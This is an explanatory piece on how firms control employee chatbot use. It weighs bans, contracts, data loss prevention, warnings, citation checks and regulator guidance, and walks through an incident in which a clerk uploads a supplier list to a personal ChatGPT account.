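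### Bans against approved access

A chatbot ban is the broadest control a firm has, if employees obey it. The provider receives no text to review, train on or hand to a court, and employees receive no invented sources from a chatbot. A ban is also easy to announce, and a firm that enforces one can show a court that it took reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets.

The usual objection to bans is that people don't obey them. Michael Rinehart of Securiti, a data security company, told Dark Reading in 2023 that firms may do better to give staff a safe way of using chatbots than to ban them, because people will get round a block on something so useful. His company stood to gain if firms took this advice, but a natural experiment supports his reasoning. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for most of April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital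 Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other European countries and found a significant rise in the use of tools that get round internet blocks.

The same paper found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. A later version with over 36,000 users found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The effect of a ban on productivity is therefore unsettled.

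Blocking something in a firm also differs from blocking it in a country. Staff can't easily install such tools on a locked company laptop, but they don't need to, because most carry a phone. The firm's block then moves the pasting to a device the firm can't monitor.

Approved access also has drawbacks. Staff who have a good chatbot will put more text into it and get more invented sources from it. Licences cost money. An employee may also assume that approval of a product covers her free account with it. I know of no argument that settles whether every firm should provide approved tools. No published field experiment seems to have given them to some employees, withheld them from others, and counted how often both groups pasted sensitive data on any of their devices.

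In practice, firms often choose which kinds of material staff may put into a chatbot. SK hynix, Samsung's rival in memory chips, was considering ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot in June 2026, starting with work unrelated to what Korean law designates as national core technology, according to Seoul Shinmun's *삼성 이어 SK하이닉스도 챗GPT 도입 검토…“AI가 새로운 경쟁력”* (2026). This seems sounder than banning chatbots entirely, because it is easier for staff to keep a short list of secrets out of a chatbot than to give up a tool they want all day, and they have an approved tool for everything else.

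### Contracts, zero retention and in-house models

A business contract restricts what the chatbot provider may do with a firm's text, but the provider still receives it. The contract doesn't stop a court from demanding stored chats, and it doesn't cover an employee who logs in with a personal email address.

Some providers let a firm's network add a marker to each request so that only the company workspace will open. This gives the contract something like technical enforcement, but only for traffic that passes through the firm's network or its managed devices. The firm also has to check that nobody has switched on data sharing for an individual project.

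Zero data retention removes most of the provider's stored copies, but a litigant can still ask for any log the firm itself keeps for audits or disputes.

An "in-house" chatbot can be either of two arrangements, which protect a firm to very different degrees. In one, the firm writes its own interface but sends the text to an outside company's model, as JPMorgan did at first with OpenAI's, and its protection comes from its contract with that company. In the other, the firm runs the model on machines it controls, and the developer receives nothing. Employees see much the same chat window either way, so they cannot tell from the screen which arrangement they are using.

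A locally run model can still expose secrets within the firm. If it is fine-tuned on confidential documents, it may repeat them to staff who have no right to see them. The chat logs also need the same protection as any other sensitive database. The firm has to maintain the system and is limited to models it can run. Samsung built its own model, Gauss, and still went back to outside models, which suggests that staff found them better for some of their work.

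### Filtering what leaves

Data loss prevention software usually runs in the browser, on the laptop or where the firm's network connects to the internet. It can block a request, warn the user or remove the sensitive part. The software finds a card number easily because the number has a fixed length and a final digit calculated from the others. It can also compare outgoing text with fingerprints of known confidential files, or act on a label attached to a document. A typed remark that a supplier charges $41 is harder to detect because it has no distinctive format, fingerprint or label.

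Classifiers that judge a prompt's meaning catch more confidential data, but they also raise more false alarms. Suppose employees send 10,000 prompts a day, 1% of which contain something confidential, and the software catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. These rates are invented, but not unfavourable to the software. It would stop 90 real disclosures, miss 10 and interrupt 198 harmless requests, so more than two in three alarms would be false. Staff who see mostly false alarms learn to click through them, or use a chatbot on a phone instead.

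Redaction removes the secret and lets the rest of the prompt go. The software can replace a supplier's name with "Supplier A", send the text, and put the name back in the answer. But a reader may still recognise the only Norwegian maker of a certain titanium valve. The share of details a filter catches also sounds better than it is for a long document. If a filter misses 2% of details, as OpenAI's did on a standard test, and its misses are independent, the chance that it cleans a file containing 50 of them completely is

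0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

Nearly two-thirds of such files would go out with at least one detail unredacted. Redaction can also remove the figure the question depends on. The manager can leave out the price when she asks about a notice period, but not when she asks whether $41 is too much.

Most evidence that these products change behaviour comes from their vendors. Netskope, a network security company, reported in July 2024 that 57% of users changed what they were doing after a warning. The figure doesn't show whether they gave up, deleted the sensitive part or took the text elsewhere.

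### Warnings, training and access

Better evidence on warnings comes from hospitals. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (2022) followed 444 employees who had looked at patients' records without authorisation. Of the 219 who received an e-mail about it, 4 (2%) did so again, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who received none. The trial was not randomised, and employees who learn they have been noticed have reason to fear for their jobs. But the difference is large, and the warning concerned staff misusing real confidential data, which is also a worry for firms.

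General training has done much worse in field studies of phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent e-mails to obtain passwords. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated attacks to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that warnings attached to suspicious e-mails helped, but that training shown to people who had just fallen for a simulated attack did not, and may have made them more likely to click.

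The phishing results apply only loosely here, because an employee who pastes a contract has chosen to do it, while a phishing victim has been deceived. They are consistent with what happened at Samsung, where employees had been told to be careful and still pasted confidential data three times in under three weeks. Staff still need a course, since they can't follow rules they have never heard. But a firm would probably prevent more pastes with a short warning that appears when somebody is about to paste, names the problem and offers the approved tool.

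The two remaining controls are narrow but reliable. An administrator can disable share links in a company workspace, which prevents chats there from becoming public pages, although an employee can still copy the text into an e-mail. Firms can also review permissions by looking for files that too many colleagues can open and asking each owner who needs them. The review has to be repeated because employees keep creating folders that everyone can open. Neither control affects personal accounts.

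The table shows whether each practice addresses fabrication and each way a document can leak. "Yes" means the practice blocks that kind of leak for the text and accounts it covers.

| Practice | Human review at provider | Training | Indexing | Court order | Internal retrieval | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on public chatbots | If obeyed | If obeyed | If obeyed | If obeyed | No | Reduces it, if obeyed |
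| Business contract | Limits it | Yes | Limits it | No | No | No |
| Zero data retention | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Provider's copy only | No | No |
| Model on the firm's own machines | Yes | Yes, for outside models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Data loss prevention and redaction | For what it catches | For what it catches | For what it catches | For what it catches | Some label rules | No |
| Permission review | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
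| Share links disabled | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Staff training | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly |
| Source checks | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if thorough |

### Fabrication needs its own controls

Most entries in the last column are "No" because data controls only apply to text that exists. An invented Supplier Policy was never in a file, so permissions cannot hide it and filters cannot match it. A chatbot can still cite it even if the contract forbids logging and training.

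Data controls can make fabrication more likely. A model usually answers from the relevant document when it is provided, but may guess when it isn't. If a firm heavily redacts its contracts or withholds its policies from the assistant, employees will still ask the same questions, and the model will have less information to answer them. Whoever writes the data rules should therefore decide which documents the assistant needs, as well as which it must never receive.

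The main control is for a person to open every source and confirm that it exists, that the author and page are right, and that it supports the sentence citing it. Finding the title on another website isn't enough, since the copied McKinsey reference in EY's report would have passed that test. For a claim about another organisation's operations, such as KPMG's about UBS, calling that organisation would have been a better check than any search.

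Spot checks are reliable only when a large share of the references are false. By the count of 16 false references among the 27 in EY's report, a reviewer who opened three at random had a 94% chance of picking at least one false one. If only 3 references in a list of 100 were false, a reviewer who opened ten at random would have a 27% chance. Finding an error in a spot check is a good reason to check every reference, but finding none doesn't show that the rest are correct.

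Firms also have to check the document after the last use of AI. Deloitte's staff used AI at the end of the project to complete and format citations, according to the firm, so even a careful review of the earlier draft would have missed the resulting errors. If staff use AI again after the check, they must recheck the affected passages.

A rule to verify everything is of little use if nobody in particular has to do it, as Sullivan & Cromwell's manual showed. A firm can make one person responsible for each AI-assisted document and have that person record who opened each source and when. In the English case of *Ayinde* (2025), which concerned false citations in court papers, the High Court held that guidance alone was insufficient and that leaders of legal organisations must take practical steps to see that lawyers follow it. The named person may still be lazy or overworked, and if the firm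 doesn't give her time to check, naming her mainly determines who is blamed for errors.

Disclosure lets a client decide how closely to check. A useful note would state which tool the firm used, for what, and who verified the result. A note such as "AI may have assisted in preparing this report" gives the client almost nothing to act on. Consultants have a reason to keep quiet, because clients may think less of them. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. But trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, as somebody else did in Deloitte's case.

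Support chatbots need different safeguards because no employee reads the answer before the customer does. A firm can confine the bot to its published policies, have it link to the relevant page, and pass other questions to a person. After Cursor's bot invented a login rule, the company began labelling AI answers in its e-mail support, which warns customers but doesn't correct a wrong answer.

### What regulators and standards bodies expect

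The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024. It lists twelve risks, including data privacy, information security and "confabulation", its term for hallucination, and suggests actions for each. These include keeping an inventory of AI systems, defining acceptable uses, examining suppliers' data practices, writing security duties into contracts and planning for incidents. NIST also suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's output, both before and after introducing the system.

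The profile is a useful list of things a firm might forget, and it rightly treats invented sources and leaked data as separate problems. It creates no legal duty and sets no threshold for passing. It also doesn't estimate how much any action reduces the risk, so a firm could adopt dozens of its suggestions without knowing whether staff paste less confidential data into chatbots.

Privacy regulators are more specific about public tools. In guidance from October 2024, Australia's federal privacy regulator recommends as best practice that organisations not enter personal information, especially sensitive information, into publicly available chatbots. After the child protection case, Victoria's information commissioner ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using generative AI text tools, block a list of these tools for two years from November 2024, and check regularly for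 new ones. The Dutch authority leaves room for employers to allow chatbots if they set clear rules on what staff may enter.

These positions fit the material, since a single wrong sentence about a doll might have affected a child's safety. Few purchasing contracts carry that kind of risk. For lawyers, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, also from July 2024, requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a tool that may learn from it. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. Under the opinion, lawyers should also check the output to a degree that suits the task.

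### One wrongly uploaded file

At 10:20, a clerk in the manager's department tries to upload a supplier list to the company's chatbot. The list has 140 rows with contact names, mobile numbers and unit prices. Twelve of the suppliers are self-employed, and their rows also give home addresses and bank account numbers. The data loss prevention software recognises the account numbers and blocks the file. The clerk has letters to send, so she uploads the list to ChatGPT on her own laptop instead. At 15:00 she reconsiders and tells the security officer.

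The officer first finds out which account received the file. The chatbot's menu shows that the clerk used a personal plan under her private e-mail address, so he has to treat the upload as a disclosure to an outsider. If she had used the company workspace, the provider would have owed the firm confidentiality, and the officer could probably have deleted the file, recorded the event and checked whether any supplier's contract forbade the use.

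Before anyone deletes anything, the clerk saves the conversation and the exact file, and photographs the training and memory settings and the list of share links. She does this herself while the officer watches, because it is her account and the firm has no right to her password. If the firm expects a lawsuit involving one of these suppliers, its lawyers should approve the deletion.

She then checks for a share link, the one route a stranger could use that afternoon, and finds none. She deletes the chat, the separate copy in her file library and any memory drawn from it, and turns training off for future chats. She doesn't rate the answer, because a rating could make the whole conversation available for training. OpenAI may still hold the text for up to 30 days. The officer also sends OpenAI a deletion request, mostly for the record, because he can't verify the result.

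Next he sorts the contents by the harm they could do. The file has no passwords or access keys, which would need changing at once. The unit prices fall under non-disclosure agreements with nine suppliers. The names and mobile numbers are fairly harmless personal data. The twelve bank accounts with home addresses are worse, because a fraudster could use them to send a convincing false invoice or impersonate the supplier.

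If the General Data Protection Regulation applies, the firm must decide whether to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. Counting from the clerk's report, the deadline is 15:00 on Friday. The firm need not finish investigating by then, because the regulation allows it to supply details in stages.

The officer should notify the regulator. He can skip this only if a risk to people is unlikely, which he would struggle to justify in writing with bank accounts in the file. Only OpenAI seems to have received the file, and the clerk deleted it within hours. European regulators' guidance treats a mistaken disclosure as less serious when the firm can trust the recipient to delete the data, but OpenAI promised confidentiality to neither the firm nor the twelve suppliers, its staff may read some chats, and the firm can't confirm the deletion.

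Whether the firm must tell the twelve suppliers is less clear. The law requires it only if the risk is high, which it probably isn't, because there is no share link and no sign of another reader. If the clerk had posted a link on a forum, the firm would have to tell the suppliers without undue delay and warn them about false invoices. The firm needs to check the nine non-disclosure agreements separately, because a supplier may be entitled to notice of any disclosure, even a harmless one, and some contracts allow less than 72 hours to give it.
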